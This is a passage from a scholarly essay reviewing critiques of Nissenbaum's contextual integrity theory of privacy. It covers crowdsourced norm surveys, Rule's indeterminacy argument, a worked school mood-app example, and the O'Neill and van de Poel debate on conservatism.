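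Paul Dourish, a computer scientist, had earlier criticised the idea that a context is a container with activity inside it. Two friendly colleagues may drift from a work problem to one of their marriages without leaving their office, then return to work when one of them says they should get on. Nobody could have marked the boundary in advance, because they made it by talking, yet both would know which remarks were not for the manager. This is a problem for an engineer who needs a list of contexts before the software runs, but less of one for the theory, since the colleagues themselves could tell the contexts apart.

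### Networks with no context given in advance

On a social network, a person's colleagues, manager and mother may all receive the same post. Such networks have no agreed contexts, roles or norms for a program to look up, so Natalia Criado and Jose Such (2015) designed a software assistant that infers them from users' behaviour. It treats each group of densely connected users as a context and tracks which topics its members discuss. It scores a topic as appropriate in a group if members discuss it often and inappropriate if they rarely mention it, and updates the score as their habits change. The assistant warns users before they send a message that looks out of place or would carry information from one group into another.

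In simulations the assistants learned the norms even when only a small share of users followed them, and they reduced the number of inappropriate messages without raising many needless alarms. So software can make some use of contexts that weren't defined in advance. But the design depends on two substitutions. The first is to use how often information flows in a certain way as a stand-in for whether that flow is proper. Benthall and colleagues objected that the most common flows are not the same thing as norms. People seldom tell their workmates about a death in the family, but it isn't improper to do so, and gossip about the manager's divorce doesn't become acceptable because an office repeats it every day. Cohen had already objected to Walzer that a standard inferred from what people do cannot be used to criticise what they do.

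The other substitution concerns messages that reach several groups at once, which the assistant assigns to the group with the most recipients. If Alice writes to three workmates and two cousins about her mother's illness, the assistant treats it as a work message. Software needs some such rule, but nobody would accept a headcount as a reason for deciding the context this way. In another paper in the review, Tierney and Subramanian let users choose from a library of ready-made contexts, each with its own roles and access rules. This removes the guesswork, but it relies again on individual choice, which Nissenbaum had hoped to escape.

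Both designs concern what users tell each other, and leave out the company that runs the network. Criado and Such's assistant has to keep track of all past messages, but they do not discuss who else may read those messages. Benthall and colleagues suggested a separate "operator context", with its own roles and duties for whoever runs a platform. Benthall was more pessimistic in his dissertation the following year, *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018). He argued that if norms belong to particular spheres, a platform that spans many spheres operates outside those norms more than it breaks them, so he looked to law, markets and technical design instead.

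### Nested contexts, fields and goods

The most conservative repair keeps Nissenbaum's spheres and adds structure to them. By January 2019 Michael Tschantz, a computer scientist, was working with her on a formal account of how small contexts combine into larger ones. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019), a progress note on a research-project website, reports their working hypothesis that a smaller context may take its values from the purpose of the larger one around it. A counselling office in a school would then serve education, and one in a clinic would serve health care, even if the two counsellors had the same training and said the same things. The hypothesis handles nested contexts well but is less helpful when a context sits inside two larger ones that overlap. If a health service employs the counsellor and a school houses her, the hypothesis gives her work two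 purposes and no way to rank them.

Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Contexts are Political*, proposed a more drastic change. They drew on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described society as a set of fields in which people compete for money, connections and recognition, and the American sociologist Neil Fligstein, who divided a field's members into incumbents and challengers. On this view, a context exists because a dominant group maintains it, and its norms last because they suit that group. A company that offers a hospital or a family some convenience in return for routing personal information through its data centre is a challenger trying to rewrite the field's rules in favour of people with capital. At the school, the teachers and the counsellor are the incumbents and the app's maker is the challenger.

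This explains much that Nissenbaum's account leaves obscure. The edges of contexts are unsettled because people are fighting over them, and Google and AT&T had reason to want "context" to mean a business model. But the approach has serious drawbacks. Benthall and Haynes acknowledge one, which is that a defender of contextual norms can no longer say that they express the general will of society. Field theory describes who maintains a norm and who benefits, but it gives no grounds for calling any field more legitimate than another. They think it could still fit a liberal society in which democratic control keeps the dominant groups answerable to the public. It also undercuts Nissenbaum's presumption in favor of existing norms. She took a norm's survival as a sign that it served the context's purposes, but if Fligstein is right, it may only be a sign that the norm's beneficiaries are still in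 charge.

In 2019 the Dutch philosopher Marcel Becker objected that Nissenbaum had drawn her idea of context from writers with different aims. Bourdieu analysed power, whereas Walzer asked how a society ought to distribute its goods, and anyone who wants a standard for judging information flows has to know which of them to follow. Becker followed Walzer and proposed to identify each context by the goods people pursue in it, and to permit or forbid flows according to whether they serve those goods.

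Becker borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to say which goods count. Internal goods are those that people can achieve only by doing an activity well, such as a fine combination in chess. External goods such as money, power and prestige can come from almost any activity, or from cheating at it, and one person's gain tends to be another's loss. For Becker, a hospital's revenue is an external good, so it cannot by itself justify a flow of patients' records. He also thought that basing the theory on goods would make it less conservative than basing it on a list of existing practices, because a good education, for example, can take many forms, including new ones.

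Becker's proposal gives the analyst a reason for her choice of context, which neither nesting nor fields can provide. She can ask what good the mood scores serve. But people disagree about the good of a practice, much as Dworkin said they disagree about the meaning of medicine, and a single flow may serve more than one good. The scores might help the girl both learn and get well. Commerce is harder for Becker because he takes its core value to be earning money, an external good. He can therefore reject a company's claim that its business model is a context, but he has little to say about what a shop may properly do with a customer's address, although shops and customers have long had settled expectations about that.

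### Clear cases

Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that some cases are clear even if the boundaries between contexts are vague. Nissenbaum herself contrasts courts, stock exchanges and hospitals, which have many rules about information, with parties, shopping malls and beauty parlours, where explicit norms cover only a fraction of what people might pass on. A surgeon who sells a patient's diagnosis to a newspaper has violated the norms of health care, even if it is hard to say which context a wristband belongs to.

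This is a good answer to the argument that blurred edges mean there are no contexts. It does not help with the mood app, because the girl's scores fall well inside two or three contexts at once. She is clearly a pupil and somebody's daughter, and she is confiding in a person whose job is to look after her. Sharper boundaries would not tell the analyst which norm to apply. The clear cases may also be those where the theory is least needed, because professions and legislatures have usually dealt with them already.

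Overlapping contexts cause no problem, however, when their norms agree. If the app's operator sold the children's scores to an advertiser, the sale would breach the norms of schools, clinics and families alike, and the analyst could record a prima facie violation without deciding which of the three contexts applied. She can therefore begin by testing a flow against every reasonable candidate context. She needs to choose between them only if the results differ, as they do when the counsellor writes to the form teacher.

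Applying the strictest norm may not resolve those cases, because the norms may not run from lax to strict. Under the norms of health care, the counsellor would ask the girl, while under those of family life, the counsellor would ring her parents. If the girl is miserable because of something happening at home, a call to her parents could be the most harmful disclosure of all. The counsellor needs a reason for preferring one norm to the other that does not come from the name of the context.

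## Whether the test gives one answer, 2016–2019

The counsellor may be stuck for either of two reasons. She may not know what pupils, parents and teachers expect to happen to the mood scores, which she could find out by asking them. Or she may know what they expect, and what is likely to follow if she writes to the form teacher, but still not know whether the girl's safety matters more than her say in who hears about her misery, which a survey of the school could not settle.

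Critics use "indeterminacy" for two problems that need different remedies. Factual indeterminacy is uncertainty about which norm prevails, and better evidence ought to reduce it. Value indeterminacy is disagreement about how to rank the things a norm serves, and it can persist even when two analysts have all the same evidence. In the second half of the 2010s, Nissenbaum and several colleagues used surveys to address the factual problem, while the American sociologist James Rule argued that contextual integrity could overcome neither problem.

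### Asking students about 1,411 disclosures

In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) tried to find the privacy norms of American higher education by asking students. Nissenbaum was one of the seven authors. The team listed types of information, transmission principles, and people who might send or receive information about a student, such as professors, teaching assistants, librarians and parents. A script then combined the entries into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a professor may share a student's grades with the student's teaching assistant if the assistant keeps them confidential.

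The lists yielded about 28,000 combinations. Two of the researchers removed those that made no sense, leaving 1,411, and the team put these to 451 people aged 18 to 26 who were studying at an American college or had recently left one. Each person answered 88 or 89 questions for two dollars, so each question received about 30 answers.

Two-thirds of the students gave the same answer on only 415 of the 1,411 questions, or 29 per cent, and on 36 they split evenly. They also rejected far more flows than they approved. In *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), the same team wrote that the method finds norms with "strong majoritarian consensus". That may be true of the clearest flows, but most had a modest majority at best.

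Someone also has to decide how large a majority makes a norm. The team counted 315 acceptable flows if a bare majority was enough and 115 if it took two-thirds, so at least 200 flows changed from proper to improper with the cut-off. The team also measured how often the resulting rules contradicted each respondent's own answers, and found the fewest contradictions with cut-offs between 40 and 60 per cent. That result was nearly guaranteed, since siding with the majority on each question always leaves the fewest people outvoted. A designer has a reason to choose a bare majority if she wants to outvote as few people as possible, but a reason to set the cut-off higher if she thinks wrongly exposing a student is worse than wrongly keeping a secret. She cannot determine from the survey which of these to care about.

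The figures are also less reliable than they look. The team scored a flow by its share of all answers, including those that called the question ambiguous or unrealistic. If 14 people said yes, 8 said no and 8 called the question ambiguous or unrealistic, the flow failed, although nearly twice as many people accepted it as objected. With 30 answers to a question, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 18 percentage points, so a 60–40 split could easily come from an evenly divided student population.

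The team used a theorem-proving program to search the approved norms for contradictions. With the two-thirds cut-off, it found 59 conflicts in which students accepted each step in passing information along but not sending it directly to the final recipient. At least two-thirds agreed that a teaching assistant may tell a professor about the attendance of a student who is doing badly, and that the professor may tell the head of department. Only 17 per cent would let the assistant tell the head directly. These answers can be reasonable even though the head can end up with the same information either way, because a professor who receives the report can decide that it isn't worth passing on, and direct reporting removes that decision. Pupils with the mood app might similarly accept that their scores go to the counsellor, and that the counsellor warns a form teacher when she is worried, yet object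 if the app also sends the scores to the teacher.

### Vignettes

Kirsten Martin, a management scholar then at George Washington University, used a different technique, the factorial vignette survey. Respondents rate short invented scenarios in which the researcher varies several details at once to measure how much each detail affects the ratings. Martin surveyed mobile phone users in four rounds between May 2013 and February 2014, and 1,915 respondents rated 77,480 vignettes, or about 40 each.

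Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, quote a typical vignette from a comparison of Americans and the Dutch. In it, Instagram acquires a year's record of someone's physical activity and infers the person's political views from it to help build a national database of citizens. Respondents rate how far they agree that this use of their data is appropriate and that it would concern them.

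Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, used the method on 569 people to test the privacy scholar Alan Westin's account of why people disagree about privacy. Westin had sorted Americans into "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned", and defenders of notice and choice could argue that people who differ this much should choose for themselves. Martin and Nissenbaum varied who received the data and what they did with it, and found that these details mattered much more than the group a respondent belonged to. Even the unconcerned judged that the vignettes, on average, did not meet their privacy expectations. People who disagree about privacy in general may therefore agree about a particular disclosure once someone describes it fully. This is good evidence that contextual norms exist and that researchers can find them.

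This evidence is about groups, though, and an average rating can hide disagreement. A vignette that half the respondents find harmless and half find outrageous gets the same average as one that everyone rates near the middle. The crowdsourcing study is more informative here because it counted how the students split on each question.

Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, studied tracking in public places through a pilot survey of 1,200 people, a nationally representative main survey of 1,500 and a follow-up of 300. Respondents consistently objected most to data brokers. How long the tracking lasted also mattered to them, but duration was no longer significant when the vignette included what the tracker had inferred. Respondents were far more alert to tracking when a vignette named the place, such as home or work, than when it referred to GPS coordinates.

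People judge the two vignettes differently, even though both may describe the same disclosure, since a company that holds a customer's coordinates can find the hospital on a map in seconds. This makes it hard to infer a norm from a survey. A fuller description shows more of what the company knows, but it doesn't settle which answer is right, because every description leaves out some detail, and a company and a privacy campaigner would disagree about how much to include.

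### What a majority can show

All these surveys measure what people find acceptable, whereas Criado and Such's software assistant only counted what people did. A majority answer establishes an expectation, but Nissenbaum's test depends on whether the norm behind it is legitimate. She and Martin call popular opinion "but one determinant of legitimate privacy expectations", in a line that Diamantis quotes, and they expressly set questions of legitimacy aside in the location study.

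One reason for caution is that respondents may not know the facts, and people can hardly have approved of a data flow they don't know about. Shvartzshnaider, Sanfilippo and Apthorpe, in *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, analysed 284 responses to a survey about smart-home devices and found widespread confusion about what the devices send. A few respondents seemed to be learning from the survey that such devices communicate with one another.

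A majority may also have little at stake. Suppose the school polls a year group of 150 pupils on whether the counsellor may forward low scores to form teachers, and 120 say yes. Most of the 120 tap a cheerful face every morning, so their scores will never be forwarded. If 25 of the 30 who object are the pupils who are miserable, the school has learned what its pupils expect but has good reason not to rely on it. The result also depends on who is polled. The crowdsourcing team surveyed students and recent graduates, but professors and registrars have to live by a university's norms too, and parents would probably answer some of the questions differently.

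Most later researchers have studied what people expect without going on to judge the practice. Kumar and colleagues reviewed research on how people use computers and found that studies which analyse data with the theory rely mainly on surveys. They divide Nissenbaum's nine-point procedure into five steps that describe a practice and four that judge it, and they found that few studies reach the last four. They recommend applying all nine to interviews, where people can explain what bothers them about a flow. Diamantis points out that none of the twenty computer science papers that Benthall and colleagues reviewed based its technical work on the evaluative part of the theory. A survey does produce a percentage that an engineer can program, or that a tester can use as the correct answer when examining a language model, but that percentage only measures how many people approve.

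### Rule's critique

Rule (2019), in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, accepts that a theory which could tell justified disclosures from unjustified ones, by looking at the relationships and purposes of a setting, would be very attractive. He denies that Nissenbaum has one. His argument, parts of which Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, and Diamantis quote in their own critiques, runs roughly as follows:

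1. An analyst who applies the test must first identify the norms of the setting. But people contest most social norms, and norms are especially volatile where practices change quickly, as they do in privacy.
2. Several interpretations of the "correct" norm are therefore possible, and thinkers lean towards whichever fits the views they already hold.
3. Once she has a norm, the analyst must pass from a description of how people behave to a directive about how they ought to behave.
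4. She does so with the help of values such as justice, fairness and democracy, which Rule calls "textbook cases of essentially contested concepts". People who understand these words perfectly well still disagree about what they require.
5. Conscientious analysts with different politics and personal histories will therefore reach different verdicts on the same facts.
6. So their verdicts are better understood as "friendly persuasion" than as discoveries of unique right answers.

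Rule thinks Nissenbaum pictures social norms as something like "a very complex and well-debugged computer program", with a routine for every part of life. He attributes her success to the flexibility of her doctrine. Policymakers who want to defuse conflicts between privacy advocates and people who want new uses of data find it appealing, he argues, because each side can find its own view in it. His explanation fits the events of 2012, when both privacy campaigners and Google welcomed the White House's "respect for context".

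The surveys give Rule some support on the contested norms. The students in the crowdsourcing study were close in age and education, yet on 71 per cent of the questions neither answer had the support of two-thirds of them. The surveys give less support to his claim that people read norms to suit their existing views. If those views were the main influence, Westin's "unconcerned" should have been content with vignettes that troubled the "fundamentalists", but on average they weren't. Rule could reply that he was writing about analysts, who have positions to defend, and that members of the public with no stake in the answer are a poor guide to how advocates will behave.

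Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, follows Rule and argues that finding the norm is never a purely factual matter, because Nissenbaum uses "prevailing" to mean the norm that deserves to prevail. Her example is library borrowing records. Nissenbaum took strict confidentiality as the norm for these records from the Library Bill of Rights, a professional code. But after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA Patriot Act also governed them, and it allowed librarians to pass them to the government. An evaluator who cared most about security might say that the Act supplied the norm.

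In 2001 the theory gave an answer to this. Confidentiality was the entrenched norm and the Act introduced the new flow, so the government had to show that its practice was better. By the time Nissenbaum's book appeared in 2010, the Act was nine years old and the answer was less clear, because she does not say how long a practice takes to become entrenched. More polling of librarians and their readers would not have settled the matter either. Even if it had shown that most of them preferred confidentiality, the evaluator who cared about security could have accepted that and still asked why their preference should bind the police.

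Rule objects that Nissenbaum moves from "is" to "ought". If he means that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from facts about behaviour alone, he is right, but Nissenbaum does not try to. She adds moral premises, namely the presumption in favour of entrenched norms and the standards by which she evaluates a new practice. Her argument has no logical gap, but anyone who disputes a verdict can dispute the premises, or accept them and weigh the values differently.

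Rule's standard of success is also very demanding. In another passage that Diamantis quotes, he looks for an analysis that would bring all reasonable observers to similar conclusions in any given case, whatever their politics. The law of negligence does not meet that standard, but people still find it useful to ask whether a driver took reasonable care. Disagreement also does not prove that no answer is right, since one of the analysts may be mistaken. But knowing this does not help someone who has to use the test decide which analyst is mistaken.

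### Three units of safety, two of autonomy

An invented calculation shows how value indeterminacy arises. Suppose everyone at the school agrees that forwarding the girl's scores to her form teacher gains three units of safety, because the teacher will watch for signs that she is getting worse, and costs two units of autonomy, because the girl loses her say in who knows. Nobody can really measure either value in units, so this is only an illustration. Let *s* be the weight an analyst gives to a unit of safety and *a* the weight she gives to a unit of autonomy. Forwarding the scores is then better than keeping them in the counsellor's office if

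3*s* − 2*a* > 0, or in other words *s*/*a* > 2/3.

The verdict depends on whether the analyst gives safety more than two-thirds of the weight she gives autonomy. If she weights them equally, forwarding scores 3 − 2 = 1 and she recommends it. A colleague who gives autonomy double weight gets 3 − 4 = −1 and advises against it. They agree about the norm, the consequences and the relevant values, and neither has made a mistake in applying the test. Both can use Nissenbaum's three layers of evaluation to identify what to consider, but the theory doesn't set numerical weights.

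Evidence can still decide some cases, because it moves the threshold. Suppose reasonable people all give safety between half and twice the weight they give autonomy. If forwarding gained more than four units of safety, the threshold would drop below a half, and all of them would forward the scores. If it gained less than one unit, the threshold would rise above two, and all of them would keep the scores private. The test gives one answer in both of these cases, but not when the gain is between one and four units. "Indeterminate" therefore describes particular cases better than the theory as a whole, and Rule's argument does not establish how many cases are indeterminate. Disputes that reach a committee are probably indeterminate more often than ordinary disclosures are, since people seldom argue about obvious cases.

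### Purposes, judgement and structure

Nissenbaum expects the purposes of the context to narrow the weighing, and to some extent they do. The app company's revenue, for example, is not a purpose of education, so that part of the evaluation gives it no weight. Considering the purposes can also help the analyst notice facts she had overlooked, such as the risk that pupils will start tapping the cheerful face. If that risk cuts the gain from forwarding to one and a half units of safety, the threshold rises to four-thirds. An analyst who gave the two values equal weight would then change her mind, even though she still has no guidance on what the weights should be.

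Purposes are less helpful when people disagree about what they are, as Dworkin had argued about American medicine. Prégent, drawing on Rule, similarly argues that the dominant values of American health care may be commercial. She adds that Nissenbaum seems to describe the values of a context as they ought to be, without explaining how an analyst should choose between those and the values that prevail. At the school, people can argue that either safety or autonomy serves the purposes of education, so appealing to those purposes does little to settle the disagreement between the analyst and her colleague.

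A second defence is that every theory of privacy needs judgement. Diamantis grants this but replies that indeterminacy comes in degrees. If privacy depends on consent, a company that never disclosed its practice has clearly violated it. If privacy protects what is not public, someone who reads a bedside diary without good reason has also clearly violated it. Under contextual integrity, he suggests, there may be no clear violations, because an analyst must always ask how efficiency, security and other values bear on the case. He claims that, as a matter of mathematics, a test with more contested values must be less determinate.

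Extra values make a verdict less certain only when they conflict with the others; when they support the same conclusion, they make it more secure. A surgeon who sells a patient's diagnosis to a newspaper offends against autonomy, fairness and the purposes of medicine, and only a very odd weighting of those values could justify the sale. A rule can also give a definite answer and still be bad. Under a strict consent rule, the school could settle the girl's case by having every pupil tick a box on the first day of term, though many people would doubt that a fourteen-year-old who ticked it had given meaningful consent. The appeal to judgement therefore defeats the charge that contextual integrity is uniquely vague, but not Diamantis's more modest claim about degrees, since in contested cases an analyst who asks only about consent has fewer things to weigh.

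The best defence is that a framework can organise a disagreement without ending it. In 2019 Nissenbaum claimed that the theory provides grounds for accepting or rejecting new practices, and grounds may fall short of a verdict. At the school, the five parameters suggest an option that a plain choice between forwarding and silence leaves out. The counsellor could change the transmission principle and ask the girl first. Perhaps this gains only two units of safety, because some pupils would refuse, but it costs no autonomy. The options then score as follows, with silence at zero:

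| Weight of safety to autonomy | Forward without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 1 | 7 | 6 |

Asking first is better than staying silent, whatever weights the analyst gives safety and autonomy. It is also better than forwarding, unless she gives safety more than twice the weight of autonomy. She and her colleague gave the school opposite advice earlier, but both can now recommend asking first without agreeing on the weights.

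This concedes a good deal to Rule, because the two of them have found a proposal both can accept, which is closer to his friendly persuasion than to a unique right answer. It also depends on someone thinking of a better option, and sometimes there isn't one. If the counsellor asks and the girl says no, the counsellor must again choose between forwarding the scores and keeping them to herself, and her choice will depend on the weights.

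## Unjust norms and the charge of conservatism, 2020–2023

The counsellor and the analyst had something to weigh only because the app was new. If the school had kept its old practice, nobody would have asked an analyst about the quiet pupils its teachers overlooked.

A test that begins by looking for departures from established norms can therefore obstruct a change that would do good, such as an app that finds the quiet pupils, and can also miss a wrong that everyone is used to. Critics call both failures conservatism, but the evaluative step corrects only the first, because an analyst who finds no violation never reaches that step. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider require an evaluation if a flow breaches a norm or if no norm covers it, but they end the analysis if the flow conforms.

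### The contributors who left

Researchers who rely on norms can miss a wrong even when they are looking for one. McDonald and Forte (2020), in *The Politics of Privacy Theories*, argued that using social norms to measure privacy "mismeasures the concerns of individuals whose concerns are not the norm". For example, most people give their real names on social networks, but someone who is poor or belongs to a minority may lose opportunities by doing so, and so may censor herself or stay off the network.

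Their main case comes from Wikipedia and similar projects that rely on volunteers. Forte and colleagues had interviewed contributors who worried about their privacy. A medical student had stopped adding information about women's health because she didn't want the pushback. A software developer hid his location because he thought some people objected to his program on political grounds. A woman from Iran asked "braver" friends from other countries to post for her when a topic might look political. McDonald and colleagues then interviewed the organisations that ran such projects, and found that they saw anonymous posting mainly as a way to make it easy for newcomers to start. When volunteers discussed how to handle anonymity on the English Wikipedia's public mailing lists, worries like the medical student's seldom came up.

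The people a norm hurts most are also the most likely to leave, and once they leave they cannot argue about it. Suppose 1,000 people would like to edit an encyclopedia, and 100 of them fear harassment if their names appear. If 80 of those 100 stay away, only about 2 per cent of the remaining 920 will object to real names in a survey, instead of 10 per cent of the original 1,000. A larger sample would not help, because it would be drawn from the same 920 people.

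McDonald and Forte trace the problem to Walzer, drawing on the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin. Walzer relied on dissenters to expose unjust practices by appealing to principles their rulers professed. Okin objected that dissenting ideas are less likely to appear the more completely one group dominates a society. If a ruling group persuades everyone to accept its ideology, its society passes Walzer's test of shared understandings, even though it is among the most unjust by his other standard, which forbids dominance across spheres.

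They also claim that contextual integrity assumes everyone in a context will suffer equally from a privacy violation. This is unfair to the full theory, since the first layer of Nissenbaum's evaluation covers who bears the burdens and who gains power. It is fairer to how researchers often use the theory, because Kumar and colleagues found that few studies get as far as the evaluation. The part of the test that might pick up the medical student's situation therefore usually goes unused.

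McDonald and Forte propose starting from vulnerability instead. They define vulnerable people as those who are more likely than others to suffer privacy violations and are harmed more by them, which may include survivors of domestic violence and undocumented immigrants. To explain this vulnerability, they use intersectional feminism, which studies how disadvantages of race, sex and class compound one another, and queer-Marxist theory, which adds the question of who profits from a norm. They allow for a more modest version, in which researchers keep contextual integrity but deliberately recruit vulnerable people into their studies. At the school, an analyst who took this advice would talk first to the children for whom a low score could be dangerous, such as a girl whose father would punish her for it.

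This is an improvement because it shows the analyst where to look, but she still has to decide how to respond to what she finds. One person who has been harassed may need anonymity to write, while another may want the project to identify her harassers. Both are vulnerable, and a project cannot fully meet both requests.

### An objection that one person can make

In *How to protect privacy in a datafied society?*, Gstrein and Beaulieu (2022) compared contextual integrity with several legal approaches and worried that it could make individual autonomy and dignity secondary, although international human rights law requires states to protect both. If social norms set the standard, a person who disagrees with the majority may find it harder to insist on her own choice. They also feared that the companies with the most to gain from personal data would have the most resources to shape the norms,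 and could use that influence to weaken the protection some countries already offer.

Their survey contrasts contextual integrity with the right to "informational self-determination", which the West German Federal Constitutional Court recognised in December 1983 after a conflict over a census. The court derived this right from human dignity and the free development of personality. A citizen who invokes it does not have to show that her neighbours share her unease. Nissenbaum's evaluation also includes autonomy, but only as one value among several, so the analyst can find that other considerations outweigh it.

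A right also lets its holder object to a practice that has gone on for decades, without having to point to a new technology or a breach of custom. *Do patients and research subjects have a right to receive their genomic raw data?* (2020), a bioethics paper, likewise starts from a liberal framework of values and rights, brings in context afterwards, and doubts that existing informational norms are morally binding just because they exist.

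But rights have weaknesses too. Gstrein and Beaulieu report that critics of the German right consider it utopian and hard to enforce, and they concede that consent has become an imperfect tool for controlling data. A right to be left alone also doesn't entitle a quiet pupil to be noticed. Even so, Gstrein and Beaulieu identify a feature that contextual integrity lacks, a way for one person to start an evaluation when everyone else is content.

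### From privacy to technology in general

Elizabeth O'Neill, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, kept the presumption and extended the theory from privacy to the full range of human values in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022). She redefined the theory's central term so that a context has integrity to the extent that its characteristic norms and practices advance the shared ends of the people who take part in it. By a person's "ends" she means everything that person values, including moral convictions, wants and goals.

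Under this definition, integrity can be low even when nobody breaks a norm. If a school's customs frustrate what its pupils, parents and teachers all want, the school has little integrity on a day when everyone follows the customs perfectly. The procedure O'Neill built on the definition runs in outline as follows:

1. The evaluator asks whether a technology is likely to disrupt entrenched norms, including norms that hold across several contexts. If it is, she records a prima facie violation.
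2. She asks how the technology is likely to affect the ends of individuals.
3. She asks the same about shared ends, both general ones and those specific to a context. If the disrupted norms were advancing these ends, the violation is genuine. If they were getting in the way, it isn't.
4. She reaches a verdict. At this point she may reject the society's shared ends, or appeal to ethical principles that the society doesn't accept.

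O'Neill gives the artificial womb as an example of a disruption that might pass. It would upset many norms, including the expectation that women have a special role in raising children, and parents would lose the bond that can form during pregnancy. But the evaluator might find that some of those norms hinder equality, that parents could bond with a child in other ways, and that the technology would greatly improve the health of mothers and babies. She could then approve it even though it would disrupt a very old practice.

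In the meantime O'Neill recommends caution, on the principle known as Chesterton's fence. In G. K. Chesterton's parable, a reformer wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it, but he is not allowed to until he finds out what it was for. O'Neill reasons that people who do not understand why a norm exists should be careful about changing it, because it may serve a shared end they have not noticed. Nissenbaum had also treated a norm's survival as a sign that it does something useful. Chesterton's rule is easier to satisfy, though, because it only requires the reformer to understand the old norm, while Nissenbaum also requires proof that the new practice is better.

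### Van de Poel's three cases

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, replied the same year in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022). He welcomed the procedure as another tool for assessing technology, but described three kinds of case he thought it would handle badly.

The first kind is environmental damage. Coal plants contribute to climate change and may endanger humanity's future, but they don't necessarily disrupt any norm. Most norms developed before environmental damage was a major issue. Some energy technologies either arrived when no norm applied to them or reinforced the norms that did.

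In the second kind, a technology deepens an injustice while everyone follows the rules. Van de Poel thinks digital technology produces many such cases. Suppose landlords have always been free to write to a tenant's previous landlord, but few did. Once email makes this quick, nearly all of them do it. None of the five parameters has changed, because the same people exchange the same information on the same terms, but a tenant who once complained about damp may now be unable to rent a flat.

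The third kind is technology that blurs contexts. Social media mix friendship, work and public debate, and leave people unsure which norms to follow. O'Neill had advised evaluators to check the norms of every context involved. Van de Poel replied that social media might need norms quite unlike the existing ones, and that the deeper question is whether people should want technology to blur these contexts.

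He concluded from the cases that some wrongs never trigger the test, because they do not disrupt an entrenched norm, and that the presumption can protect norms that do not deserve it. Norms may last because they serve shared ends, but also because they serve the powerful or the existing social order, and they may be "deeply immoral". When a new problem arises, changing the norms too slowly may be the greater danger. A society that took fifty years to study its norms about burning coal would have followed Chesterton's rule, which guards against reckless reform, and still made a terrible mistake.

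Van de Poel also doubted that shared ends could serve as the final standard. If "ends" include everything people value, they include mistaken or trivial values, and the definition gives no reason to rank one above another. He suggested that an evaluator might instead ask whether a technology supports important human capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, though he did not insist on this.

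### How much caution a norm deserves

O'Neill (2023), in *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change*, answered that the presumption should not weigh the same in every case. Its strength depends on three things:

- **Age.** An old norm is more likely to be deeply embedded, and society has had longer to deal with its side effects. Many supposedly traditional practices, such as the nuclear family, are not very old at all.
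- **Understanding.** The better people understand what a norm does, the more confidently they can change it, even if it is ancient.
- **Changed conditions.** The more the surroundings have changed since the norm arose, the less reason there is to defer to it.

O'Neill added the last of these in response to van de Poel. It deals well with climate change, since norms that developed when few people burned coal are poor evidence of how billions of people should produce electricity.

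The condition about understanding partly addresses norms that serve the powerful. If the reformer learns that a landowner put up the fence to keep villagers off common land, he has done what Chesterton asked and may pull it down. Other norms protect the weak. Mussgnug (2024) defends a "moderately conservative" extension of contextual integrity to artificial intelligence in *Technology as uncharted territory*, and points to the rules of medical research. The Nuremberg Code followed abuses in German concentration camps, and the Belmont Report followed those in the Tuskegee syphilis study. A hospital that wanted to relax these rules would have good reason to learn their history first.

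But the fence stays up while the reformer investigates, and the villagers cannot graze their animals in the meantime. The landowner may also be the one who holds the records. A rule requiring understanding before change is fair only if the people who want the change can get the information and somebody limits how long they must wait.

A norm's age is the weakest of the three because people correct only the effects they hear about, as with open voting in Britain. Wikipedia's editors could keep a norm for fifty years without learning how it affected contributors who left in their first week.

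### Rescue or concession

O'Neill grants van de Poel's other point, that some wrongful technologies pose no threat to contextual integrity. For the coal plant, she imagines a society that prizes industry and wealth and does not value nature. The evaluator examines the society's norms and ends and finds no violation, but at the last step can still argue that nature is valuable in itself and condemn the plant.

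This lets people follow the procedure without approving of the plant, but contextual integrity contributes nothing to the verdict. An evaluator who already has the argument about nature could have used it from the start. One who hasn't thought of it gets little help from the earlier steps, which examine what the society already does and wants. Telling evaluators to look for such an argument may be good advice, but it doesn't show that contextual integrity works.

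O'Neill concedes van de Poel's point about coal, but the concession is smaller than it sounds. Van de Poel had said only that the approach might not uncover every morally relevant effect of a technology, which probably no procedure could do.

Her answer about injustice is much better because it relies on her own definition of integrity. The evaluator looks at the effects on ends whether or not she has found a breach. In the landlords' case, she would discover that tenants with a history of complaints cannot find anywhere to live. If landlords and tenants both want people to have secure homes, she can say, without going outside the theory, that rental customs served that end badly even before email and that society should change them.

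It works only where the victims and the beneficiaries share an end that the practice frustrates. In the society Okin feared, where everyone has come to accept the hierarchy, the evaluator would find that the norms advance the shared ends very well. She would have to fall back on the last step and her own moral views. O'Neill accepts this and treats the evaluator's own ends as decisive. That frees the evaluator from tradition, but an evaluator who works for a landlords' association may then reach a different verdict from one who works for a tenants' union. Rule had made much the same complaint about Nissenbaum's test.

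The repair also creates more work, because O'Neill's evaluator has to study the effects on everyone's ends each time and can no longer use the norms to decide which cases to skip. This reduces the presumption mostly to advice about how carefully to proceed.

### Scanning messages before encryption

The opposite failure, obstructing a good change, is easier to see when nobody is sure whether the change is good. In *When PETs misbehave*, Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) used contextual integrity to examine three privacy-enhancing technologies, which are technical methods for limiting what a system reveals about people. Anonymous credentials let someone prove she is over eighteen without giving her name or date of birth. Homomorphic encryption lets a company compute with hospital records, for instance to train a language model, without being able to read them. Client-side scanning checks a phone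 for illegal material, such as images of child abuse.

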